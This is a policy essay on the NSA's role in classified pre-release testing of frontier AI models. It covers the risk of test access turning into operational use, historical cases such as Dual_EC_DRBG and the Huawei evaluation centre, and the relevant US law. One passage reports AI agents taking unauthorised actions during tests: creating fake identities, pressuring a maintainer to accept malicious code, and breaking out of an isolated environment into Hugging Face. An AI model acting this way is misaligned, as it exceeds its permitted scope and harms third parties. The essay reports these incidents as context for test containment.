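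Trump gave intelligence officials a role again on October 4, when he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that would coordinate federal work on AI. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other members included Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

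The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. Clayton and Cairncross would run a working group on the accord. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

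The task force's leaders warned companies that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated", yet its first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Gold (2026) reports in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the task force was instead concentrating on using current law to make companies behave responsibly. Developers would then face pressure from officials' existing powers, some of which are much stronger than anything in Executive Order 14409.

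Michael's part of the work is the most closely connected to appropriation. He was to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Officials need such warnings to respond to incidents. But a detailed jailbreak report can also show how to remove a model's restrictions, and Michael works for the Defense Department, which was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over restrictions on military use. No public evidence shows the department using reports this way.

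### The reported rejections of models

On December 6, 2026, VandeHei reported in Axios that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed them down. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He did not name his sources and said only that he had picked up his information during a week in Washington and San Francisco.

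Part of the claim may refer to the June export controls, which are already public. They covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and a journalist could fairly say that the administration had pulled both models back. Outright rejections would be new, as Forlini's list of government reviews that summer includes none. The government worked with Anthropic to strengthen the security of its two models before they became available again, and it worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July. Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

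Even without a licensing system, officials could reject a model by threatening to use export controls or simply asking the company to hold it back. A company that sells to the government, and has seen a competitor's models disappear from the market, might treat a request as a command. If it quietly agreed, there might be no published decision for a court to review. VandeHei's claim is therefore plausible but hard to check.

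The same article contains evidence that companies can sometimes resist. It reports that the administration asked developers to pause work that could help defeat encryption, and that it was unclear whether all of them had done so. The people who spoke to VandeHei may also have had reasons to exaggerate the government's control. He praised the handling of the encryption problem as "smart, proactive thinking", an impression that would benefit both officials and companies. He also judged that the NSA's hidden role "almost certainly" influenced the choice of Clayton to lead the task force, but his only support was that Clayton oversees the agency.

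### The case for the NSA's lead

The NSA's main qualification is its experience of breaking into networks and defending them. It advertises a "hacker mindset", decades of work with AI and extensive knowledge of threats. Politicians outside the agency also value its skills. Representative Himes called it the place "where our real computational brains are", according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

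The agency's secret knowledge of what hostile states can already do would also help it choose a sensible threshold. A model that merely matches tools Russia or China has used for years adds less danger than one that lets a small criminal gang do the same things. A civilian tester without access to this intelligence could easily set the threshold too low or too high.

The NSA may also be better equipped to contain the tests, provided it runs them on the sealed networks it already uses for secret work. In August Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, as Nextgov reported. One agent created fake identities and pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code, though the maintainer refused. In July an OpenAI model had broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face from a test environment that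 was supposed to be isolated.

Early testing can help defenders too. Section 2 of the order creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury in consultation with the NSA and others, to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. If a model finds serious flaws during a test, the NSA could report them to the clearinghouse before criminals have the model, though the order does not clearly require it to.

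Brianna Rosen, who directs research on frontier security at IAPS, welcomed the classified benchmarks and closer coordination with industry as "important steps toward a more systematic approach". Some of her colleagues wanted the order to cover more. Bearman argued that it should include chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and models' ability to speed up AI research. Joe O'Brien wanted the NSA to consider models that companies use internally and don't plan to release. These may be the most capable models, but the order's access window fits them poorly because it depends on a planned release.

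Himes, who also wanted a role for the Commerce Department, urged officials to cultivate their relationship with Anthropic instead of damaging it. There is also a practical reason to do so, because a voluntary test depends on developers' willingness to submit their models.

### The case against

Most objections are to the rules around the test, and a person can accept these objections and still want the NSA's experts to write the tasks. Developers don't know the threshold unless officials choose to share it. The order gives them no appeal, and the public cannot see whether officials examine a disfavoured company's models more severely than a rival's.

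Honest mistakes would also be hard to find. A benchmark can easily mislead if a task contains an accidental shortcut that makes a weak model look dangerous, or if testers fail to draw out what a strong model can do. Researchers normally discover such faults by examining one another's tests. Because this benchmark is classified, only people with security clearances can examine it, and Rosen and O'Brien found no apparent role in the process for independent evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside check.

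Congress's intelligence committees could provide some oversight by questioning the NSA in secret, but the order does not require the agency to tell them which models it has labelled or what it has done with them. Rosen considered congressional oversight important for building confidence in the process. Britain's institute publicly disclosed when its own tests went wrong, but a similar accident in a classified programme might remain secret.

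Gathering the information in one place also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warned that sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could become a target for malicious actors. Even a developer that trusts the NSA completely might worry that someone will steal its secrets from the agency.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes letting research centres that work under government contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would add a second technical opinion without publishing the test. It would do less to protect developers from the government, because the Defense Department, which includes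 the NSA, would choose the assessors.

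## When the testing agency also uses the model

Executive Order 14409 put the NSA in charge of finding out how dangerous frontier models are. On June 5, 2026, three days after signing the order, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which told defence and intelligence agencies to use the best of these models. This gave the NSA a second reason to want them. An agency with both tasks could gradually start using the models for more than testing, which is the mildest form of appropriation.

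### The memorandum of June 5

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". Agencies had 120 days, until October 3, to revise their purchasing rules so that their staff would no longer have weaker models than the public.

The memorandum also gives the NSA several jobs that overlap with testing. The NSA's AI Security Center must help form partnerships with willing companies to protect their models, including from distillation. These partnerships may involve joint red-teaming and help with vetting personnel. The NSA must also help write standard methods for testing AI used in national security, and help start "joint AI data and model exchanges", which would let agencies share models for work they have in common.

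Developers are most likely to worry about the exchanges. The testing order calls for limits on how the government uses a model it receives early. The published memorandum has no such limits and does not mention models received for testing, so it leaves open whether one could end up in an exchange. A developer's agreement with the government or the memorandum's classified annex, which was due by September 3, could rule this out, but outsiders cannot check either.

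Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that their staff "depend on for their missions". This is reasonable for a model the government has bought, because the supplier could otherwise switch it off during an operation. The clause does not seem to cover a model that is only being tested. But if staff began to rely on such a model, officials could cite the clause to argue that the developer should not be able to take it back.

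The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". An agency could therefore stop buying a company's products and still test its models.

*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), written for the Arms Control Association, treats the order and the memorandum together as signs of a more cautious approach. That description fits the order better than the memorandum, which demands reliable and lawful AI but lists faster adoption as the first of its four policies.

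### What the NSA has done with Mythos

The NSA was using a frontier model before either directive existed. On April 19, 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, from two unnamed sources, that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 organisations and named only 12. One source said the NSA was among those not named. Axios could not establish how the agency was using the model, but most other users were scanning their own systems for flaws.

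The NSA apparently began the same way. According to Curry (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, it first used Mythos on its own systems, then looked for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, and by June was exploring offensive uses. The claim about offensive uses comes from a Financial Times report, which also said about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* summarised the same report as saying that offensive use was already happening. Neither account establishes that the NSA has used Mythos in live operations. Curry called this unclear, and according to Tom's Hardware, the Financial Times's sources did not know whether the engineers were helping with such operations.

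Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, later said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The Economist's defence editor then wrote that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), the official said the NSA's red teams had been using the model in an authorised exercise to test the security of internal networks.

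The New York Times published the fullest account in August. As Defense One summarised it, current and former officials said the NSA was using versions of Mythos "on an experimental basis" to test the defences of US military networks and to evaluate how well the model could identify weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

The second purpose is hard to classify because "evaluate" could describe two different activities. The NSA may have built replicas of foreign networks and run Mythos against them to test the model, or it may have run Mythos against the real networks, which would also be intelligence gathering because every weakness the model found would be a possible way in. It is unclear from the summary which of these happened.

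These reports rely almost entirely on anonymous sources, and the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, would not say which models the agency uses. Still, several news organisations have reported that the NSA uses Mythos, and none of the accounts contradicts this. The evidence for defensive work is also fairly good, but the evidence for offensive work is weaker. No public account describes a specific operation.

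### The terms of the NSA's access

The NSA got Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations early access, mainly for cyberdefence. This access was unrelated to the government's classified test, which did not exist in April. The official quoted by the Economist's editor said the red teams' authority to use Mythos came from Glasswing and that they had since lost that authority.

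In June some NSA analysts learned that they would lose access to Mythos 5, a version with some cybersecurity safeguards removed for vetted users, because of the administration's own export controls on Anthropic's newest models. One of Defense One's sources thought the agency might keep earlier versions under "prior arrangements". The government first restored access to Mythos 5 for around 100 organisations and then lifted the controls completely, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

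By August the New York Times was reporting that the NSA had "carveouts", or special exceptions, with Anthropic. Nobody has published them. They might permit work on foreign networks, which would go beyond Glasswing's mainly defensive purpose, or they might only let the NSA keep using Mythos while the rest of the Defense Department was in dispute with the company.

### Telling one kind of access from another

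Kosiba's word, "access", covers a purchased service, a copy on government machines and a security test. All three can involve the same model and even the same staff. They differ in what the developer has agreed to, and telling them apart would require records.

| Kind of access | What the developer has agreed to | Records that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchased service | Any use the contract allows | Licence, invoices and the company's usage logs |
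| Government-hosted copy | Depends on why the developer supplied it | The contract's stated purpose, the list of staff with accounts and the agency's own logs |
| Security test | Evaluation only | Test agreement, test plan, end date and proof of deletion |

Using a model is sometimes easy to tell apart from testing it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to federal customers through an approved business service in August, a month after their public release, and an agency that signed up was an ordinary customer. The hardest case is a copy on a classified network, because a copy for testing and a copy for daily work could be technically identical.

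Mythos Preview does not fit neatly into any row. Anthropic gave the NSA access as a user, not as an official examiner, even though the model was not on general sale. The reports of lost access mention both analysts and red teams, which suggests that more than one part of the agency had access. That would be odd for a pure security test but normal for a tool in general use.

### A hypothetical flaw found during a test

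Suppose an NSA tester asks an unreleased model to attack a copy of a popular email server, and the model finds a flaw that would let an outsider read everyone's mail. The tester learns of the flaw first. If the model is running on the developer's machines, the developer may also see the flaw in its logs and could warn the company that makes the server. The developer wouldn't see it if the model were running on a sealed government network, so only the government would know about the flaw.

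The Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the American counterpart of GCHQ's procedure, then applies. Under the charter the White House published in November 2017, an agency that finds a new and publicly unknown flaw submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The NSA runs the secretariat that passes the submission to other agencies. If they disagree, the case goes to a review board with members from the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department, as well as departments such as Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security.

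The board weighs the flaw's value for intelligence, military operations or law enforcement against how many people use the product, how much harm the flaw could do and how likely others are to find it. If members cannot agree, they vote, and an agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council's process. The manufacturer should hear of a decision to disclose within seven business days where possible. Each year, the board reconsiders any flaw that was kept secret.

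When an unreleased model finds a flaw, the tester knows roughly when other people will be able to find it too, which is unusual. Once the model is on sale, any customer who gets past its safeguards could use it to attack the same server. The approaching release strengthens the case for disclosure, because the secret will soon lose its value and the manufacturer needs time to fix the flaw. It also gives intelligence staff a reason to exploit the flaw quickly.

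The process is slow compared with the test. The charter allows 13 business days for a disputed case to reach the board, and up to seven more to tell the manufacturer the decision. Together these come to four weeks, not counting the board's own deliberations, while the government's early access lasts 30 days at most.

The charter also lets agreements with private companies restrict what the government discloses. A badly drafted nondisclosure clause meant to protect an AI developer's secrets could therefore stop the NSA from warning the maker of the email server. The charter was written with software and hardware flaws in mind. A prompt that defeats an AI model's safeguards may not count as one, so the NSA might be free to keep such a prompt without review.

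An older version of the policy, which the digital rights group EFF (2015) published, dealt with testing directly. A flaw found during an evaluation that a government body had requested was not exempt from review, but that body could learn of the flaw when it entered the process.

No statute requires the government to keep the current rules. When the charter came out, Andi Wilson of the think tank New America told reporters that it was "policy not law" and that any administration could change it "with the stroke of a pen", according to FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017). A group of senators had proposed putting the process into law earlier that year.

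### How the clearinghouse could change the path

The flaw could also be reported to the Treasury-led clearinghouse under Executive Order 14409, whose job is to confirm flaws, coordinate repairs, and prevent duplicate searches. The White House launched the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle.

If the NSA's tester sent the email flaw to Gold Eagle, officials whose main concern is protecting banks and hospitals would learn of it early. They would have strong reason to push for a repair, and keeping the flaw secret would become harder. But the order does not require the NSA to send it, and it does not specify whether the equities process comes first.

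Information could also flow the other way, from the clearinghouse to the NSA. To prevent duplicate searches, the clearinghouse has to know what its participants are looking for and what they have found. If the NSA can see this, it could learn that a company is about to discover a flaw the agency has been using in secret, and use it as much as possible before it is fixed. No public source reports that this has happened, and whether it could depends on who can read Gold Eagle's files.

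SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that officials had not publicly specified at the launch which agency would run the programme day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first.

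### Whether test access has become operational use

The public record clearly shows one agency in both roles, the NSA. It helps run the classified test and decides which models count as covered, while its staff use a frontier model and want more of them. The two roles are also close together within the agency. David Imbordino, who heads its cybersecurity directorate, wants AI to help analysts sort through the huge volume of data the agency collects, and his directorate works on both intelligence collection and cyberdefence, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*.

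No public source shows that the NSA has used a model in operations after receiving it for testing under the order. The reported use of Mythos began before the order, through Anthropic's own programme. This is weak reassurance because the test is classified and the rules on use are unpublished, so the public would probably not know if misuse had occurred.

The closest thing to a counterexample comes from Britain. Axios reported in April that the NSA's counterparts in the United Kingdom, presumably GCHQ or its cyber security centre, had said they had access to Mythos through UK AISI. The British government's description of the institute's partnerships does not confirm this. If the report is right, a model reached intelligence staff through a testing body, which supports the fear that access can spread. But Axios did not report what the staff used it for or what Anthropic had agreed to, so the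 report does not show operational use.

### The reply from agreement and expertise

Defenders of the NSA can answer that Anthropic supplied Mythos knowingly, and that a company that sends engineers to help an agency use a model has little reason to object to that use. In CPO Magazine's *Inside Source Claims Anthropic Has Sent Mythos AI Engineers to NSA*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that contractors with security clearances have always worked beside the people who run offensive operations, and that only the tool has changed.

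If the reports are accurate, this reply works for Mythos, because use that the developer agreed to is not appropriation, even when the use is offensive. Government pressure might have made the agreement less than voluntary, but Anthropic had shown that it could refuse. It had lost a Pentagon contract by insisting on limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Neither limit covers hacking foreign governments' networks. The reply would not work for a developer that had agreed only to a test.

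There is also a good argument that people who use a model make better testers. They learn which instructions get the most out of it and where it fails, and they know whether a result would matter in a real attack. The NSA, for example, ran an exercise on its own classified networks that a civilian institute could not have run. Breaking Defense's *'Hot competition': NSA deputy sounds alarm on China threat, AI race* reported Kosiba's statement in August that adversaries were investing in AI "designed to penetrate our networks", so speed matters too. An agency that kept its testers and users completely apart would learn more slowly what such tools can do.

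This is a strong reason to let the NSA's hackers help design the test and interpret its results. They can do both using what they have learned from models the agency has bought, without taking the test copies back to their own work.

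## Earlier security reviews of commercial products by intelligence agencies

The NSA and GCHQ examined commercial security technology long before anyone asked them to look at AI models. Their past conduct gives some indication of whether an agency will use what it sees only for the agreed purpose. The best-documented cases are an NSA centre that assessed companies' security products, an encryption standard that the NSA helped a civilian agency write, and a British centre that inspects equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.

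### The NSA's Commercial Solutions Center

Officially, the NSA's Commercial Solutions Center let technology companies have their security products assessed and presented to government buyers, according to a Guardian report that The Hindu reprinted. The Guardian reported that the center also had a secret role, in which the NSA used its relationships with companies to insert vulnerabilities into security products. The report, published on September 5, 2013, was part of a joint investigation with the New York Times and ProPublica into documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The Intercept's *A Redaction Re-Visited* (2016) quotes one of these documents, a 2010 memo about the NSA's "aggressive, multipronged effort" to break widely used internet encryption.

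The leaked documents support this claim only indirectly. The NSA's *Project BULLRUN* (2010) is a guide to what staff had to keep secret about the agency's work against encryption. It says codebreakers worked with the center "to leverage sensitive, cooperative relationships with specific industry partners" and so improve the NSA's ability to defeat encryption, but it does not mention weakening products. The NSA's *SIGINT Enabling* (2013), a budget request for $254.9 million, lists inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems as one purpose of the project it would fund, but does not mention the center.

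The Guardian's account is still plausible because both documents describe secret cooperation with industry to get around encryption. The NSA's *Classification Guide for Cryptanalysis* (2005) also confirms that the agency modified commercial security products to make them exploitable and obtained cryptographic details of such products "through industry relationships". But none of these documents shows that the NSA weakened a product after a company submitted it for assessment.

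Some companies may have agreed to help. ProPublica's *NSA Documents Suggest Close Relationship Between NSA, U.S. Companies* describes a later leaked inventory that refers to "contractual relationships" with American companies, without naming any. If a company agreed to weaken its product, the NSA deceived the company's customers but took nothing from the company against its will. According to the budget request, the altered systems' security would remain intact "to the consumer and other adversaries".

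The leaked documents describe secrecy rules that protected the NSA, but no safeguards for companies or their customers. The BULLRUN guide did not make it secret that codebreakers worked with the center, but it made the purpose of that work top secret. A company bringing a product to the center could therefore have learned that the two groups worked together, but not why.

Today the NSA runs a separate programme, Commercial Solutions for Classified, for commercial products that protect classified data. The agency develops the security requirements with industry and universities and publishes them. A company can see in advance what the NSA will require of its product, but not what else the agency might do with the information it receives.

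### The Dual_EC_DRBG standard

Encryption depends on keys that outsiders cannot guess, so it needs a reliable source of unpredictable numbers. The NSA contributed a method for generating them, Dual_EC_DRBG, to a standard that NIST published in 2006. The method had a potential backdoor, a hidden way to defeat its security.

The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. The curve comes with a rule for adding points, so multiplying a point by a number means adding it to itself that many times. Working backwards from the result to the number is impractical. In simplified form, the generator holds a secret number s and does two things at each step:

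- It calculates sQ and outputs most of the digits of that point's horizontal coordinate.
- It calculates sP and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as its next secret number.

Suppose the person who chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. From one output, that person can recover the point sQ by trying every possibility for the missing bits and checking the guesses against later output. A common version has 16 missing bits, or 65,536 possibilities. Multiplying sQ by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which reveals the generator's next secret number. The person can then predict the generator's output and any keys made from it.

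In this case, the NSA had access through its role in drafting the standard. US law requires NIST to consult the agency on standards, and the two worked on this one together at NIST and in an industry committee. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, contains the fullest account of what went wrong. NIST's staff concentrated on the methods they knew best, which did not include the NSA's elliptic-curve method.

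Cryptographers spotted the potential backdoor while the standard was being developed. The drafters added a way to generate new points but still recommended the original ones, and any product seeking NIST's validation for the method had to include them. NIST later explained that the Defense Department was already using the method and that a backdoor had seemed unlikely. It conceded that it should have asked whether to standardise a method that could have a trapdoor, rather than whether this one did. More than 50 validated cryptographic modules included the method.

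None of this proves that the NSA knew d, but the leaked budget request listed influencing standards for commercial encryption as one of the project's purposes. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the review panel, concluded that the NSA had an "undeniable incentive" to weaken standards. He also credited the agency with improving two earlier standards, the Data Encryption Standard and the Secure Hash Algorithm. NIST could not do without the NSA's advice, so it needed enough expertise of its own to recognise bad advice.

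NIST moved quickly once the leaks appeared. In autumn 2013 it issued a bulletin advising the public to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, according to a timeline by NIST cryptographer Kelsey (2015). It followed with a draft standard without the method in April 2014. NIST (2015) promised to disclose all comments on draft standards, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it. It put another $6 million into cryptography and related security work, began revising its memorandum of understanding with the NSA, and planned an appeals process for people who thought it had broken its own procedures. NIST also released emails and meeting notes from the standard's development.

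The cryptographer Tanja Lange complained in *Comments on NISTIR 7977* that NIST's proposed rules mostly described what it already did. In March 2016 NIST issued its final rules, which stressed the need for strong expertise inside the agency. This emphasis addresses the failure more directly than openness alone would, because NIST had received the cryptographers' warning and kept the method anyway.

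The scandal also cast doubt on other work by the NSA, including the elliptic curves it had generated for NIST's digital signature standard. Nobody outside the agency knew where the starting numbers, or "seeds", for some of these curves had come from. NIST announced a re-evaluation of the curves in August 2014. In 2015 it knew of no successful attack on them but called the questions about their origin "legitimate". The NSA might have avoided some of this suspicion by publishing an explanation of the seeds when it supplied the curves.

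### The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre

The Huawei centre is the closest of these cases to modern AI testing, because the company knowingly let inspectors who answered to an intelligence agency examine its products. The centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to look for security risks in Huawei equipment used in British telecoms networks, and its staff could examine source code.

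Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, but the centre's "primary obligation" was to GCHQ, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015*. The managing director at the time had worked at GCHQ for 40 years. Staff needed the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and GCHQ sponsored their applications and made sure they signed the Official Secrets Act. Some recruits resigned when they saw the vetting questionnaire. The centre had 25 employees in 2014 and 39 at the end of 2020.

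The oversight board was set up in 2014, after a parliamentary committee called for a review of the centre. A senior GCHQ official chairs it, and GCHQ decides if the members disagree. A Huawei executive is deputy chair, and the other members come from Huawei, government departments and telecoms companies.

The board's published findings were detailed and often embarrassing for Huawei. In 2019 the centre completed 42 product evaluations and found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, and it knew of no attack in Britain that had exploited these vulnerabilities. The board's members, including Huawei's representatives, approved the report unanimously, and it had no secret annex.

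The centre's procedure for reporting flaws is a useful model for AI testing. From 2012, it normally reported each flaw to GCHQ or its cyber security centre, the affected telecoms companies and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, it could delay giving Huawei the full details so that British networks could protect themselves first, as it did in 2019. During that delay, part of GCHQ knew about a serious flaw before Huawei had the full details needed to fix it. The report gives no sign that GCHQ exploited the flaw.

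The HCSEC Oversight Board's reports from 2015, 2020 and 2021 record no misuse of Huawei's source code, but the safeguards they describe were not designed to detect misuse by GCHQ. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre every year to check that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering with it. The board's *Annual Report 2021* notes that the audit did not examine access to the centre's premises or computer systems, which are obvious places to look for unauthorised copying. The board's confidentiality rule barred members from copying or disclosing information without the owner's consent but did not expressly limit how they used it.

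Huawei also had senior people on the board who could have complained. It kept funding the centre for a decade, which suggests it saw no serious abuse, but this is weak evidence because Huawei also wanted to keep selling in Britain.

Despite Huawei's cooperation, the government decided in July 2020 to remove the company's equipment from Britain's 5G networks by 2027, as Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei's overall security practices* reported. New American sanctions had prompted the decision. GCHQ's cyber security centre feared they would make some future Huawei products too hard to check.

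The public reports stopped after 2021. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cites a Telegraph report that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, decided to stop them. According to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*, the responsible department would not comment, and it was unclear whether the board was still writing reports. The safeguard had worked well for years, but it apparently depended on a minister's willingness to continue it.

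### Publication, separate staff and independent oversight

| Case | Publication | Separation of staff | Independent oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial Solutions Center | Secret role known only through leaks | Codebreakers worked with the center | None described in the leaked documents |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Method public from the start, drafting records released later | NIST and NSA staff drafted the standard together | Outside review only after the leaks |
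| Huawei centre | Annual reports until 2021 | Huawei employed the staff, but GCHQ sponsored their vetting and helped choose their managers | Outside auditors, but only for interference by Huawei |

Publication has the best record of the three safeguards. Outsiders found the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG because they could read the method, and the Huawei reports let Parliament and network operators see how bad the company's software was. But publication works only if someone can and will act on what it reveals.

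The cases provide less evidence about separating staff, because the inspectors were not fully separate from the intelligence agency in any of them. The most serious allegations concern the Commercial Solutions Center, where codebreakers worked directly with the assessors. This is consistent with the argument for separation, but a single example cannot prove it.

Oversight of the Huawei centre was thorough but focused on the government's concern about Huawei. An audit meant to reassure an AI developer would also need to examine the agency, including who accessed the model, what they used it for and whether they kept a copy.

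The Huawei centre's clean record is also less reassuring than it looks, because any misconduct there might have stayed secret. The public learned of the NSA's secret work with industry only because Snowden leaked documents, and there has been no comparable leak about the centre.

### Where the comparison with AI weights fails

The source code for a mobile phone mast is useful to a spy agency mainly because it reveals flaws in equipment that other people are using. An agency that copied an AI model could use the model itself, without having to find a flaw or break into anyone's network.

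Copying a model would also be harder for outsiders to detect than weakening a security product. A weakened product has to go out to customers, where an independent researcher may notice the problem, whereas a copied model can stay on a classified network. Even a full public report of the test results would not reveal the copy.

NIST could withdraw a bad standard and Huawei could repair its software, but a developer cannot recall a copy of its model that it doesn't know about. The developer's main protection is that models age quickly. Newer models may overtake a copied one within months, whereas a backdoor stays useful for as long as people use the product. Regular testing weakens that protection because it gives the agency a chance to copy each new model.

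The earlier cases are a better guide to what might happen to weaknesses that testers find in a model. Like a flaw in a router, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is most valuable to an attacker while the manufacturer doesn't know about it. The Huawei centre's practice of telling the manufacturer and the government at the same time would work for AI models too.

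## Legal limits on keeping and using what testers learn

The Huawei centre's board had a rule against disclosing the company's information but none that expressly limited how members used it. American and British law have much the same gap. Both protect people whose messages or personal details an intelligence agency holds, and American law also punishes officials who leak a company's secrets, but a developer has far less protection if an agency keeps what it learned from a test and uses it for other work.

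### Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon's manual

Executive Order 12333 sets the basic rules for American intelligence agencies. President Reagan issued it in 1981, and President George W. Bush last revised it in 2008. Section 2.3 allows an agency to collect, keep or share information about a "United States person" only under procedures that the attorney general has approved.

The general procedures for the NSA are in Defense Department Manual 5240.01. The department first published them in 1982 and updated them in August 2016, according to Pellerin's *DoD Releases Update of Manual Governing Defense Intelligence Activities* (2016). The NSA's *Annex A to Policy 12-3* (2022) reproduces the whole manual, replacing the general term for defence intelligence bodies with the agency's name, so the manual clearly binds NSA staff.

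A company is a US person if it is incorporated in the United States, unless a foreign government directs and controls it. Foreign shareholders alone make no difference. A company incorporated abroad is not a US person, even if an American company owns all of it, so a British subsidiary of Google would not qualify.

Being a US person gives a developer only limited protection. The manual protects information that is reasonably likely to identify a specific US person, but this excludes references to a product by its brand or maker's name, such as "Ford Mustang" or "Boeing 737". It therefore probably doesn't protect a note that Claude or GPT broke into a server by a certain method, although it would protect an engineer's name in the same note. The order and the procedures followed congressional investigations in the 1970s into spying on Americans. They were meant to stop agencies from building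 files on people, and protecting industrial secrets was a secondary concern.

Consent is one of the permitted grounds for collecting information, and information that a company volunteers counts as "collected" as soon as the agency receives it. The agency must evaluate it promptly but can take up to five years if necessary, and the agency's head can approve up to five more. If the information is about a foreign person or company but may include details about Americans, the limit is 25 years.

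Those periods are only for deciding whether to keep the information permanently. The agency can do so if the information was lawfully collected, fits a permitted category and seems necessary for an authorised intelligence mission. That mission does not have to be the one the company supplied it for. Since the NSA both defends networks and breaks into them, it could keep something it received for defensive testing because it was useful for spying. The manual's rules for sharing information with other government bodies similarly depend on whether the recipient needs it for its own lawful work.

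A separate Department of Defense annex (2021) covers signals intelligence. It would apply to intercepted messages that an analyst fed into a model, but not normally to a model that a developer hands over, because nobody has intercepted it. Defense One reported that Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, promised that a human would always "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. Such checks mostly protect the people whose information is in the data and do little for the company that made the model.

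Executive Order 12333 also lets agencies sign contracts with American companies without revealing that an intelligence agency is sponsoring them, so a developer could have the NSA as a customer without knowing it. Like the testing order, Executive Order 12333 creates no rights that a company can enforce in court. If NSA staff broke the manual's rules, the developer would have to rely on the agency's inspector general, other officials or Congress to act.

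### Trade-secret law

The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the federal criminal code, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose, without legal authority, company trade secrets they learned through their official duties. A government tester who sent a rival company the details of how a model works would break this law. Violators must be removed from their jobs and can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year, or both.

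A tester who used the same details to build a better hacking tool for the NSA would be much safer legally, because the Act prohibits disclosing the details but not using them. Telling colleagues might count as disclosure, but the Act allows any disclosure that other law authorises, and the agency could cite its own powers to share information.

The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that a company cannot sue under the Act but can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information. Such a review works well for a company that knows a release is coming, but it is little use against a secret transfer between two offices of the same agency.

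The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 is the main federal law against stealing trade secrets, and since 2016 it has also let owners sue the thief. But section 1833 exempts "any otherwise lawful activity" by a federal, state or local government body. An agency that broke into a developer's servers without legal authority therefore could not rely on the exemption. An agency that had lawful access but broke a promise about how it would use the model could argue that a breach of contract does not make its conduct unlawful.

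Even a developer that won that argument would face sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the federal government without its consent. The Economic Espionage Act does not clearly give that consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives it for some wrongs, and in 2005 a federal appeals court let the drug company Jerome Stevens pursue a claim under that law. That case also concerned disclosure, since the company accused the Food and Drug Administration of posting its trade secrets online.

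### Whether a developer could enforce the terms of a test

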